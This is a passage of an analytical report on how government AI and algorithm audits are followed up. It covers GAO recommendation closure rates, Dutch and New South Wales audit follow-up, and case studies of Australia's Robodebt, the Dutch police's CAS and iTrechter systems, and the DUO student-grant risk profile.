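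In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, endorsed a narrow interpretation of "high-impact" AI. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes OPM's guidance that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, although OMB presumes that AI for screening applicants is. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision and the AI is no longer a principal basis for it. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact.

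OPM has a point about caution, since requiring a full impact assessment for software that drafts job advertisements wastes effort that could go to riskier systems. Anex-Ries also welcomed the clearer instructions, but he objected to the part on evaluating applicants because an AI system's summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets the job even if an official makes the final choice.

OPM's argument is also circular. Research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that officials always review an AI's advice independently. An agency could check by testing the tool with its staff and monitoring how often they correct it. But those are two of the minimum practices, and an agency that assumes its officials' review is independent no longer has to carry them out. It would be more logical to require evidence of independent review before granting the exemption.

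Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's policies on government AI, suggested a simpler test to FedScoop: whether the AI plays any part in the decision-making process. Officials could apply this test more consistently, and it would cover the SBA's fraud pilot, applicant scoring and ELITE. It would also cover many harmless tools, and unless those had lighter requirements, agencies would again look for reasons to exclude them.

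Staff cuts make the current test less stable, because whether AI is a principal basis for a decision depends on how much work people still do. Suppose an official spends 20 minutes checking each file that a model has scored, and the agency plausibly labels the model as not high-impact. If the agency then loses half its staff and the official has only two minutes per file, the model's score will often determine the decision. The same software has probably become high-impact. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at USDA used the word "untenable" in October 2026. Any USDA system that avoided the high-impact label because a person checks its output now needs a new assessment.

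## How many audit recommendations are carried out?

USDA and the SBA have both promised their inspectors general that they will keep better track of their AI. The most complete public record of auditors checking whether agencies follow through covers 35 AI recommendations that GAO made to 19 federal agencies in December 2023. GAO reported in September 2025 that the agencies had implemented four of them by July.

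### How GAO closes a recommendation

GAO shows an agency its draft report, and the agency replies that it agrees, partly agrees or disagrees with the recommendations. Many agencies later give a date by which they expect to carry them out. GAO lists each recommendation as open in a public database, and its staff check on progress at least once a year. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report*, they may interview officials, obtain documents, search the agency's databases or ask its inspector general. If they conclude that the agency has done what GAO asked, a senior executive and GAO's quality assurance office review that conclusion. The agency has no part in this decision, and a recommendation it has only partly carried out stays open.

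GAO checks for evidence that an agency has carried out a recommendation rather than taking the agency's word. The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO in June 2024 that it had updated its AI inventory but didn't supply a copy, so the recommendation stayed open. The Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs supplied their inventories, but GAO found information missing from both. The Department of Transportation sent one that followed the previous year's instructions.

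However, GAO checks only whether an agency did what GAO recommended. If the recommendation was to write a plan, GAO closes the recommendation once the agency produces a good one, even if the agency's AI systems haven't changed.

A recommendation can also close because events have made it pointless, so a closed recommendation has not necessarily been implemented. One of the 35 recommendations asked USAID, the foreign aid agency, to complete its AI inventory. The State Department absorbed USAID in July 2025, so probably nobody will ever complete it. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the roughly 1,150 recommendations GAO has made to Congress since 2000 have closed, but that figure includes any that became obsolete.

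### What closed the four

| What GAO asked for | What closed the item |
|---|---|
| OMB should publish a roadmap for its AI guidance | President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which gave OMB a list of tasks and deadlines |
| OPM should list the federal rotational programs and work out how they could add AI expertise | An OPM memo of February 2024 |
| OPM should report on how to use those programs | The same memo |
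| Transportation should review its powers over AI and send OMB a plan | A plan sent in April 2024 |

GAO therefore closed four recommendations on the basis of three documents. It was right to close them, since it had asked for documents. But none of the four required anyone to test, change or stop an AI system.

It is also doubtful how much of the agencies' work resulted from the recommendations. Biden signed his order six weeks before GAO published its report. OMB had rejected the draft recommendation because it thought the order made the recommendation unnecessary, and GAO then revised the report to say that the order would satisfy the recommendation. OPM told GAO before publication that it had already made its list and was finishing its own report. GAO's questions during the audit may have prompted some of this work, but the closures don't show whether they did.

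Some of the work also did not last. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Six months later, GAO still counted OMB's roadmap as implemented, although the deadlines that had led GAO to close the recommendation no longer applied.

Ten of the other recommendations would have come closer to actual systems. They asked agencies for a plan to bring every AI application into line with a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI, or else to retire it. By July 2025 no agency had completed one to GAO's satisfaction. Fifteen more asked for complete and accurate inventories, and those were all open too. If GAO accepted all 15 inventories tomorrow, the number implemented would jump from four to 19, and the rate from 11% to 54%, without a change to a single system. (Auditors would still gain something, because they could find the systems more easily.)

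An agency's agreement with GAO's recommendations was a poor predictor of whether it would carry them out. Ten agencies agreed with all of GAO's recommendations to them, but by July 2025 only Transportation had implemented any. Several had set deadlines that had already passed, including Agriculture (1 December 2024) and Energy (31 December 2024).

### Is four out of 35 unusually low?

Between 2020 and 2024, the share of GAO recommendations carried out within four years ranged from 70% to 77%. The 11% rate for the AI recommendations can't fairly be compared with that range, because they were only 19 months old in July 2025.

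A rough correction is possible. The four-year rate covers everything GAO recommended in one fiscal year and counts what agencies had implemented by the end of the fourth year after it. The average recommendation has then had about four and a half years, or 54 months. If agencies worked at a steady pace and reached 70% by that point, the number implemented out of 35 would be

$$35 \times 0.70 \times \frac{\text{months since the report}}{54}$$

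| Date | Months | Expected at a steady pace | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| July 2025 | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| April 2026 | 28 | 13 | 4 |

The agencies were roughly on schedule for the first year and then seem to have stopped. The last row is the least certain because it comes from GAO's public list. In April 2026 that list still showed only four items as implemented, but its notes on individual items dated from 2024, so agencies may have finished more. The schedule also assumes a steady pace. If agencies usually do most of the work in the third and fourth years, the shortfall is smaller than it looks.

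The change of president probably explains part of the stall. OMB replaced its main AI memo in April 2025, about a year after issuing the previous one, and an agency told to match its inventory to the instructions has to start again when they change. Still, Trump himself issued the 2020 order behind the ten plans, and GAO listed it among the requirements still in force in July 2025.

Recommendations about AI may be harder to carry out than most. Veterans Affairs had not corrected its AI inventory by September 2025. But it has implemented 28 of the 43 recommendations that GAO has made on disability benefits since 2021, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress.

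GAO's general rate also needs careful reading, because in 2025 GAO began to allow agencies five years instead of four to carry out recommendations. The published figure rose from 70% to 77%, but both figures describe the recommendations from fiscal year 2020, first after four years and then after five. For each of the four fiscal years before 2020, agencies had carried out at least 75% of the recommendations within four years. GAO's explanation is that the problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies. That may be true, and a five-year measure is reasonable as long as it isn't compared with the four-year one.

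An auditor with a high target for its implementation rate (GAO's is 80%) also has some reason to recommend changes that agencies can easily make. GAO partly offsets this by counting results separately, and it must document that its work caused them. In 2021, for example, it recommended that the SBA develop an oversight plan for its pandemic disaster loans. The SBA added controls, including automated screening, and GAO later credited them with saving $16.6 billion by keeping out ineligible or fraudulent applicants. For an audit of a fraud model, a comparable result might be fewer honest people with delayed payments. The notes on the 35 AI recommendations include no such measurements.

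### The Defense Department's oversight office

GAO left the Defense Department out of its 2023 report because it had recently examined the department separately. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO returned to the department that October and looked at a selection of uses, including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

In 2022 the department divided its work on making such systems safe and trustworthy, which it calls "Responsible AI", into 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office oversees them, and the military services and other components carry out many of them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026.

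The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during those months that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and had trouble finding out what others were doing.

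The office has also moved down the hierarchy. Its head used to report to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-in-command, but since August 2025 has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. A warning about a system now has to go through the under secretary before it reaches someone with authority over the whole department. The under secretary's main job is developing technology, and in January 2026 the department adopted a strategy of speeding up its use of AI. GAO's evidence on staffing and meetings gives little reason to expect that the move will bring the office closer to the engineers who might fix a fault.

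GAO made two new recommendations, and the department agreed with both. The first is to define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule. The department could satisfy this with a short charter, but the council stopped meeting because its organisers were busy with something else, and a charter wouldn't give them more time. Minutes from a year of meetings, showing which problems members raised and settled, would be better evidence. The second is to address the office's workforce needs. This is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, although GAO would have to check that the department didn't close the gap by abolishing the seven empty posts.

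### Asking Congress to step in

In its October report, GAO also asks Congress to consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues. In 2022, GAO found that the department had no roadmap for completing its AI inventory, and FEDweek describes a later finding that the department lacked department-wide guidance on buying AI.

If Congress agrees, it can use powers that GAO lacks. It can pass a law requiring the department to follow the advice by a deadline, attach conditions to the department's budget, or call officials to a hearing to ask why the work isn't done.

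But Congress can ignore the request, and often does for a long time. As of April 2026, 277 of GAO's requests to Congress were open, the oldest for almost 25 years, and lawmakers had fully addressed 11 in the previous year. Members had introduced bills that would at least partly address 103 of the open requests, though most bills never become law. Congress sometimes acts many years later. In January 2008 GAO asked it to tighten the approval of experimental projects in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress did so in July 2025, by which time an AI system that GAO had criticised in 2008 would have been long out of use. Congress's budget office expects the Medicaid change to save more than $3 billion over ten years.

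Even if Congress passed a law requiring the department to produce a complete inventory, the department could produce a poor one on time. Somebody would still have to check it, and GAO is short of people and opportunities to do so. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* anticipates a cut of almost 150 posts. GAO executives testified to Congress 46 times in fiscal year 2025, about half the agency's target, partly because committees are holding fewer hearings.

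### Looking again in New South Wales

An auditor can audit the same subject again instead of asking what happened to last year's advice. In 2025, the Audit Office of New South Wales, Australia, advised agencies to create a central AI inventory and an AI policy. Its 2026 audit looked at ten agencies that use AI heavily, and IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports the results.

All ten agencies had an AI register, but when the auditors checked the contents, only four of the registers recorded the AI that the agency had formally assessed. On a tracking list, simply having a register might well have counted as full implementation. Only half of the agencies had their own AI policy, and just one had considered AI in its contracts and purchasing documents.

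These figures don't show that agencies ignored the 2025 advice, because IDM gives no comparable numbers from the year before and things may have improved. A year is also a short time for a large department. The auditors evidently thought the advice needed repeating, and this time they added a target date of 30 June 2027 for agencies to assess every AI system that the state's assessment framework covers.

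### When a promise counts as follow-up

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) publishes a rate similar to GAO's, but it counts a recommendation as followed up if the ministry has completed, started or merely planned action on it. By that measure, ministries had followed up 73% of its recommendations for 2023, up from 65% for 2022, according to its annual report, *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025* (2026).

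One of its own examples shows how little is needed for a recommendation to count. The Court had recommended that the economics minister clarify what a retraining scheme for technical jobs was meant to achieve, and how. The minister thanked the Court and promised to take the advice to heart and try to explain the goals better.

The share of recommendations counted as carried out depends heavily on the definition. GAO's notes from 2024 record at least a plan or a first step for about 30 of its 35 AI recommendations. Agencies had therefore followed up about 86% of them by the Dutch definition, but had implemented 11% by GAO's own.

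The Dutch figure also relies on the ministries' own reports of their progress. The Netherlands Court of Audit published six progress monitors between 2014 and 2023 but none in 2025, when it kept the findings in an internal database for use in other work, such as its letters to parliament about the budget. It re-examines some subjects directly, and in 2025 these included a housing subsidy and equal opportunities in vocational education. For the rest, the annual report gives only an overall percentage and four examples, so a member of parliament who wanted to know what happened to a particular recommendation about an algorithm would have to ask.

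The advantage of self-reporting is that it takes little of the Court's staff time. The Court had 313 staff at the end of 2025, and if they had to verify every reply, they would carry out fewer new audits. As a compromise, the Court could publish all the replies and verify a random sample. If it checked 50 recommendations that ministries had reported as completed and found that 10 weren't, readers would know to discount the rest by about a fifth.

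### Good reasons to say no

An implementation rate of 100% would not be ideal, because auditors are sometimes wrong. Under GAO's own standard, a recommendation should address the cause of a problem, go to someone with the authority to act, and be specific, feasible and cost-effective. An agency that can show a recommendation fails one of these tests has a good reason to decline it.

One of the Dutch refusals concerned authority. The Court suggested that the infrastructure minister use a wider mandate for the ministry's inspectorate to monitor flood safety more closely. The minister replied that the inspectorate supervises the main flood defences, while local authorities supervise spatial plans and a different inspectorate oversees the regional emergency services. If that is correct, the recommendation went to the wrong body. The same could easily happen with AI, for instance if an auditor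 told a benefits agency to retrain a model that the tax authority owns.

Cost can also be a good reason not to carry out a recommendation. If an agency plans to retire a chatbot in three months, a six-month study of its biases would waste money, and switching it off early would protect people better. Sometimes the agency has already solved the problem another way, which is roughly what OMB argued about its roadmap.

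Other refusals comply with the rules but leave the risk unchanged. Two of the 15 AI projects the New South Wales auditors reviewed had never gone through the state's assessment framework because they predated it. Retrospective assessment isn't compulsory, so the agencies could have done nothing more. The auditors answered that current guidance expects assessment throughout a system's life, so older systems need it too.

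A rate that counts promises is unfair to ministers who honestly refuse a recommendation. The infrastructure minister's refusal lowered the Dutch rate even though it came with specific reasons that an outsider could check, while the economics minister's promise to try raised it. It would be fairer to list refusals separately, each with the ministry's reason and the auditor's opinion of it. In its annual report, the Court prints the minister's reasons for refusing but doesn't say whether it found them convincing.

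## Why did some findings change a system and others not?

An implementation rate shows how often agencies follow auditors' advice, but not why they follow some of it and ignore the rest. Three cases, one Australian and two Dutch, show in more detail who knew about a fault, who could have acted on it, and what they did.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's government used an automated scheme, widely known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A computer compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office. When the two differed, it applied a fixed rule, without any machine learning.

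The system's rule for calculating earnings was at fault. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records gave one total for a whole job, often covering a full year. The agency asked people to explain the difference between that total and the earnings they had reported, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as their real earnings.

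Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and honestly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Her earnings for the year come to A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system concludes that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight while she was unemployed. It therefore demands

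$$13 \times (500 - 50) = 5{,}850$$

dollars, although she owes nothing. (The amounts are invented, but the method is the scheme's.) The rule would have worked if she had earned exactly A$1,000 every fortnight. It was most likely to fail for people with irregular work, who are also the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Anyone with her payslips could have found this error without seeing the code or knowing any statistics, so its survival needs explaining.

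### Five years of warnings

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Social Services set welfare policy, and the Department of Human Services paid the benefits and collected the debts.

| Date | The warning | Who could act | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law | Senior officials in both departments | Kept planning the scheme |
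| February 2015 | A briefing told Scott Morrison, then social services minister, that the law would have to change | Morrison and the cabinet | Approved a later proposal stating that no change was needed |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone did not prove a debt | Human Services | Neither appealed nor changed the rule |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised the scheme's letters and website | Both departments | Accepted the recommendations and kept averaging |
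| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was unlawful | Social Services | Left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, reached the same conclusion | Ministers | Stopped raising debts on averages alone that November |

The 2014 advice reached officials who could have stopped the scheme, but they had a reason not to. The government expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion, and changing the law would have meant asking parliament to approve a method that plainly attributed income to some people who had not earned it.

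Each of Carney's five rulings settled one person's case. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. If the department had appealed, the next level would have published its ruling, and every other claimant could have cited it. The department accepted each loss instead, so it could go on applying the rule to everyone else.

The Ombudsman's investigation came closest to a conventional audit. His office had seen the 2014 advice and a newer internal opinion that accepted averaging as a last resort, but his report did not say whether averaging was lawful. It called the debts accurate based on the information the department had. In the example above, A$1,000 is the correct average of the woman's earnings, but that average does not show whether she owed money. Ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme. Deloitte's later review of Australia's jobseeker penalties at least had to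 compare the system's rules with policy. The same comparison would have exposed Robodebt's fault if the reviewer had also checked the legislation.

Litigation finally led to a court ruling. Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, but the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The next claimant, Deanna Amato, had a case that was harder to end this way because the department had already taken her tax refund, and she could claim interest on it. The government conceded her case in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid.

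A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, and she faulted Morrison for not asking why the cabinet proposal no longer included the need for new legislation. Morrison rejects that finding. Holmes made 57 recommendations, including that experts outside government should be able to examine the rules behind automated decisions.

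By then the government had agreed to refund about A$750 million of the roughly A$1.76 billion it had unlawfully claimed, and to cancel the remaining debts. A class action settled in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation, or less than A$300 each for about 400,000 people. Their lawyers went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. Money can't repair all of the damage. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

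### What auditors found in the Dutch police's forecasts

The Dutch police developed the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) in 2014. Every week this learning algorithm scored areas, not people, for the likelihood of offences such as burglary, and local teams used the predictions to plan their work.

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* reported that six of the nine failed its basic requirements. The Court had looked for algorithms with a high risk of irresponsible use, so the two-thirds failure rate may not hold for all government algorithms. The three that passed were technically simple. One matches number plates to names and addresses so that traffic fines reach the right people.

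CAS failed on several points. According to the full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the police had not checked CAS for bias or assessed its effects on privacy, and they had collected more data than they needed, including nationality data that CAS didn't use. The Court did not find that CAS discriminated, but could not rule it out. If officers had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, the historical data could lead CAS to keep sending them back there.

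The state secretary for digitisation asked the departments whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms during repairs. The organisations' own information and privacy officers answered and reassured her. But the Netherlands Court of Audit called the police's response "particularly worrying" and advised the responsible minister to ask the police to deal with the risks.

### What the justice minister promised

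That minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, answered questions from two members of parliament in June 2022. In the published exchange, *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (Mutluer, Van Baarle and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022), her main commitments were that the police would check the model and its data for bias again, keep better records of such checks, and use less data. She gave no date for the bias check, although the members had asked for one.

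She also saw no need to switch CAS off. The Court had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as fully effective, and she described most of the other problems as poor record-keeping about measures the police had taken. That is a weak defence of a bias check, because without a record nobody else can tell whether the police did it properly. She pointed out that the justice inspectorate had reviewed the code in 2021 and found it clear. But the inspectorate gave no opinion on the Court's concerns, and clear code can still produce biased forecasts.

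Her better argument was about feedback loops. If two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime but police patrol only one of them, they will record more offences there, and a system trained on those records will send them back to record still more. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius explained that CAS avoided most of this by relying mainly on crimes that the public reported. This is convincing for burglary, which victims usually have a reason to report, but less so for drug dealing, where both parties usually want to keep the police away. A second exchange that November, *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), records that the police were still investigating whether officers' own observations had got into the data. The minister also accepted that the public's reports might be biased.

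In November she added that the auditors had applied the wrong law. They had used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but separate Dutch legislation governs police data, and the police had concluded that it did not require a privacy assessment for CAS. She may have been right about the law, but she conceded that nobody could predict whether applying the correct one would have changed the result. The police had started an impact assessment anyway.

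The finding did have some effect. After discussions with the auditors, the police stopped accepting certain data from the national statistics office, such as the percentage of "non-Western" immigrants in an area, which CAS had never used as an input. But CAS stayed in wide use. In 2022, 160 local teams used it for home burglary and 71 for nuisance by young people. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a list of government answers to the lower house, the minister also rejected the suggestion that the police had been reluctant to accept the audit.

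### How the police dropped CAS

On 24 February 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that the police had quietly abandoned CAS. Another member of parliament asked for an explanation, and a new justice minister, David van Weel, replied on 30 March. His answers, in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026), give three reasons:

- the exact operational benefit of CAS was unclear;
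- the criteria set for CAS no longer met current standards;
- fixing its shortcomings would have taken more effort than CAS was worth.

The police had reached this conclusion after they began to strengthen their oversight of AI about a year and a half before his reply, or around September 2024. This was more than two years after the Court's report, and Van Weel did not credit the Court with the decision. The audit may have contributed by showing that CAS lacked proper checks. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024 and which he cited elsewhere in his answers, may also have contributed. He did say that the police had changed the algorithm several times over the decade, partly in response to public concerns. They stopped using neighbourhood statistics, such as income and age distribution, after 2022.

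The minister's reasons suggest that the police were silent because they treated CAS as an old tool no longer worth maintaining, and organisations rarely announce such decisions. Nobody in this exchange asked why the police hadn't announced it, so he didn't say. He stated that the police had received no indications of actual discrimination, only expressions of concern, and he accepted that forecasts might have led to closer supervision of some neighbourhoods. But his answers contain no result from the bias check that his predecessor had requested in 2022, so people in those neighbourhoods still can't know whether CAS treated them fairly.

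### The same gaps in iTrechter

Three months after the *NRC* article, the Court published an audit of another police system, iTrechter, which analyses data from sensors such as the cameras that read number plates on motorways. The police write profiles of suspicious behaviour, and when a vehicle fits one, iTrechter reports a "hit". Officers then decide whether to follow it up, and a single hit isn't enough to justify using police powers.

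The audit in Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) covered 48 risks and was fairly favourable. The police controlled most of the risks fully or partly. The most important safeguard is that a public prosecutor, who is outside the police, has to approve each profile before use. In addition, no profile may run for more than a year.

Two of the gaps nevertheless resemble those in CAS. The police had not carried out a privacy assessment, and this time the Court stated that the law required one, because iTrechter processes personal data on a large scale. Their procedure for approving profiles also did not cover indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral criterion disadvantages one group. For example, a profile might select a travel pattern common among seasonal workers from one country.

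The motorway team whose work the Court examined did not record what happened after a hit, so the police couldn't tell how many hits officers followed up or how many of those led to anything. If they had logged, for example, 1,000 hits, 200 stops and 20 discoveries, a reader could have asked whether 180 fruitless stops were acceptable and who the drivers were. Without these records, neither the police nor their critics can show whether iTrechter is worth using.

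The software is also so old that it could fail beyond repair, and the police have intended to replace it for five years. The justice minister's reply to the Court focused on other subjects and covered algorithms in an appendix.

Parliament's digital affairs committee followed up by questioning the Court. In Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), dated 9 June, the Court answered that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination and, for about half of the profiles it had examined, had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data. The answers are clearer than the report, which mentioned only "some" profiles. But the Court can't change iTrechter, so the committee would have to question the minister to get a commitment and a date.

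### Three facts about a student

The Dutch student-grant agency, DUO, pays more to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim the higher grant while living at home, so DUO checked addresses. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk profile to help choose whom to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the profile as a simple set of rules with three inputs. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger, or lived close to their parents.

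The profile didn't use ethnicity, but it could still single out an ethnic group. Suppose that 40% of students with a non-European migration background are in vocational education and live near their parents, compared with 20% of other students. If the profile rates half of all such students as high-risk, and 10% of everybody else, the high-risk shares are

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 26\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 18\%$$

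The first group would be about 1.4 times as likely to get a high-risk rating. (These percentages are invented to show the mechanism.) The rules did not mention origin, which helps explain why the disparity went unnoticed for over ten years while DUO scored more than 350,000 students.

In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS and the investigative newsroom Investico reported that nearly all the accused students they had traced through lawyers had a migration background. Students who hire lawyers are not a random sample, so this finding could not establish how the profile treated students in general. But it raised a specific question that officials could use data to answer. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, suspended the profile while investigators examined it.

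### Testing for bias without knowing anyone's origin

DUO had no record of students' ethnicity, so Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used totals from the national statistics office for its 2023 audit. The office could count how many students in a group had a non-European background without identifying them. The auditors then compared the share of each group that the profile rated as high-risk. They required these shares to be equal, whether or not the flags proved right, which was a stricter criterion than DWP used for its benefit advances. Under European law, an agency can justify a difference if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, but Holstege and colleagues note that the profile lacked justification.

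The later paper asks whether an auditor could have found the problem without those totals. It covers 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019 and uses a method that searches for unusual groups:

1. The program puts all students in one group.
2. It finds the group in which the ratings vary most and splits it in two, according to characteristics such as education and age.
3. It repeats the second step a set number of times.
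4. It tests, on students it has set aside, whether the group with the most high-risk ratings really differs from everyone else.

For a yes-or-no rating, the variation in a group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share rated high-risk. A group with half its members rated high-risk scores 0.5 and a group with a tenth scores 0.3, so the program would split the first group. The final test needs a correction for the number of groups. If an auditor tested ten groups at the usual 5% level and none of them really differed, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be 40%. The correction lowers the threshold to 0.5% for each group.

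The group with the most high-risk ratings had relatively many vocational students, students living near their parents, and students aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. Holstege and colleagues compared this group with the official totals and found that it matched the students with a non-European background whom the first audit had identified as disadvantaged.

The method would be useful to an auditor who can't get data on ethnicity, but it doesn't replace such data. Education, age and distance were the profile's own inputs, so the program partly reproduced DUO's rules. Somebody still had to recognise who those students were likely to be. The paper isn't an independent check of the first audit, because four of its seven authors work for Algorithm Audit.

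### From apology to repayment

In March 2024 Dijkgraaf apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination. That November his successor, Eppo Bruins, announced that the government would set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 people, an average of at most about €6,000 each. The repayment plan came 17 months after the first press reports. Robodebt's victims were promised refunds almost five and a half years after the first legal advice.

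DUO's case still reflects poorly on auditing. Nobody had tested the profile for bias in the eleven years before journalists started asking, although the eventual test needed only DUO's own files and a set of official totals.

Other Dutch agencies have been slow to learn from it. The Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter from the interior ministry dated 12 June, summarises a study of how public bodies choose cases to check. The bodies studied had taken first steps towards testing for bias but had not yet made it routine, and they did not mention in their decisions that automated selection had played a part. The study was small, and the ministry warns against generalising from it.

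### How the cases score on the five tests

The five tests of meaningful review give the following results. Robodebt's column covers the period before the 2019 court cases.

| Test | Robodebt | CAS | Student grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding reaches someone who can act | Yes, in both departments | Yes, the justice minister and the police | Yes, the education minister |
| That person can judge it | Yes, with legal advice | Largely, though she disputed which law applied | Yes, with figures for each group |
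| That person is independent of the system's builders and operators | No, both departments wanted the scheme | Partly, but she relied on the police's own account | Mostly, since the profile predated him |
| A reasoned decision by a deadline | No | Reasons, but no date for the bias check | Reasons, and a quick decision without a formal deadline |
| Someone else checks the result | No | No check that the minister cited in 2026 | Outsiders confirmed the disparity, but that is not a check of the repayments |

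In the Robodebt case, the right people had the finding and could understand it, but they continued the scheme anyway, so the first two tests guarantee little on their own. The student-grant case did best on independence, partly by luck. Dijkgraaf took office ten years after DUO introduced the profile, so he could condemn it without condemning his own decision.

### Which differences mattered?

Having a named minister responsible for a system did not ensure that findings changed it. Ministers answered publicly for Robodebt and CAS throughout, and in both cases they defended the system. Whether the minister has a personal stake in the system may matter more. Morrison, for example, had taken the Robodebt proposal to cabinet himself.

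Press attention has also had mixed results. Robodebt was front-page news in January 2017 but continued for nearly three more years. Dutch newspapers covered the Court's criticism of CAS in 2022, but the police kept using it, and *NRC*'s 2026 article appeared only after they had stopped. The reports about DUO got a quick response, perhaps because they accused the government of ethnic discrimination. The Dutch cabinet had fallen in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal in which the tax administration had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

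Harm was easiest to measure for student grants, because auditors could count high-risk ratings and DUO could list the people it had penalised. Robodebt's harm could also be measured, to the dollar, but the department settled cases one at a time and nobody had to add up the total. CAS produced forecasts for areas, and no one could trace a particular stop or arrest back to them. Such tracing would be possible for iTrechter if the police kept track of its hits. An agency that doesn't record results therefore avoids producing the kind of evidence that ended DUO's profile, whether or not it intends to.

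Cost probably explains much of Robodebt's survival. Ending the use of averaging meant admitting that the existing debts were unlawful, and the scheme had created about A$34 million of them a month on average. The longer officials waited, the more the admission would cost. DUO's €61 million was small by comparison. CAS would have been the cheapest of the three to stop, since the police owed nobody a refund, yet they took years to stop it. A low cost seems to make action easier but not more urgent. Stopping a system can also create new costs. The Court noted that when the Dutch benefits office shut down a risk model in 2020, it needed more people to check applications.

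A fifth difference may outweigh the other four. Amato's lawsuit put the question of legality before a court that could give a binding answer, so the government had to defend averaging or concede. No auditor, tribunal member or journalist had been able to force that choice. But a lawsuit needs someone with a loss to claim for, and CAS left no obvious claimant.

### The limits of three cases

These explanations fit the three cases, but others would too. Four yes-or-no differences can combine in 16 ways, and three cases can show at most three of those combinations. The student-grant case had all four: a minister willing to act, heavy press coverage, measurable harm and an affordable remedy. It therefore can't show which of them were necessary. Public anger over childcare benefits could have been decisive without any of the four.

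The three cases are also unusual in that a journalist, a court or an auditor exposed them, and the government eventually stopped each system. They don't include findings that officials quietly acted on within a week, or systems that still run with faults nobody has reported. Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to treat an event as decisive when its timing may have been a coincidence.

A fairer comparison would choose cases by audit finding rather than by scandal. The six Dutch algorithms that failed an audit in 2022 would suit this, because the same auditor tested them against the same requirements and reported on them the same day. For each algorithm, a researcher could record who received the finding, what a fix would have cost, how much press the finding got and whether anyone could measure the harm, and only then look up what happened to the system. Six cases would still be too few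 to prove a cause, but they would include the ones that never made the news. The Court promised in 2022 to follow progress on all its recommendations, so it may already hold much of the evidence.

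## What would oblige a government to answer an audit?

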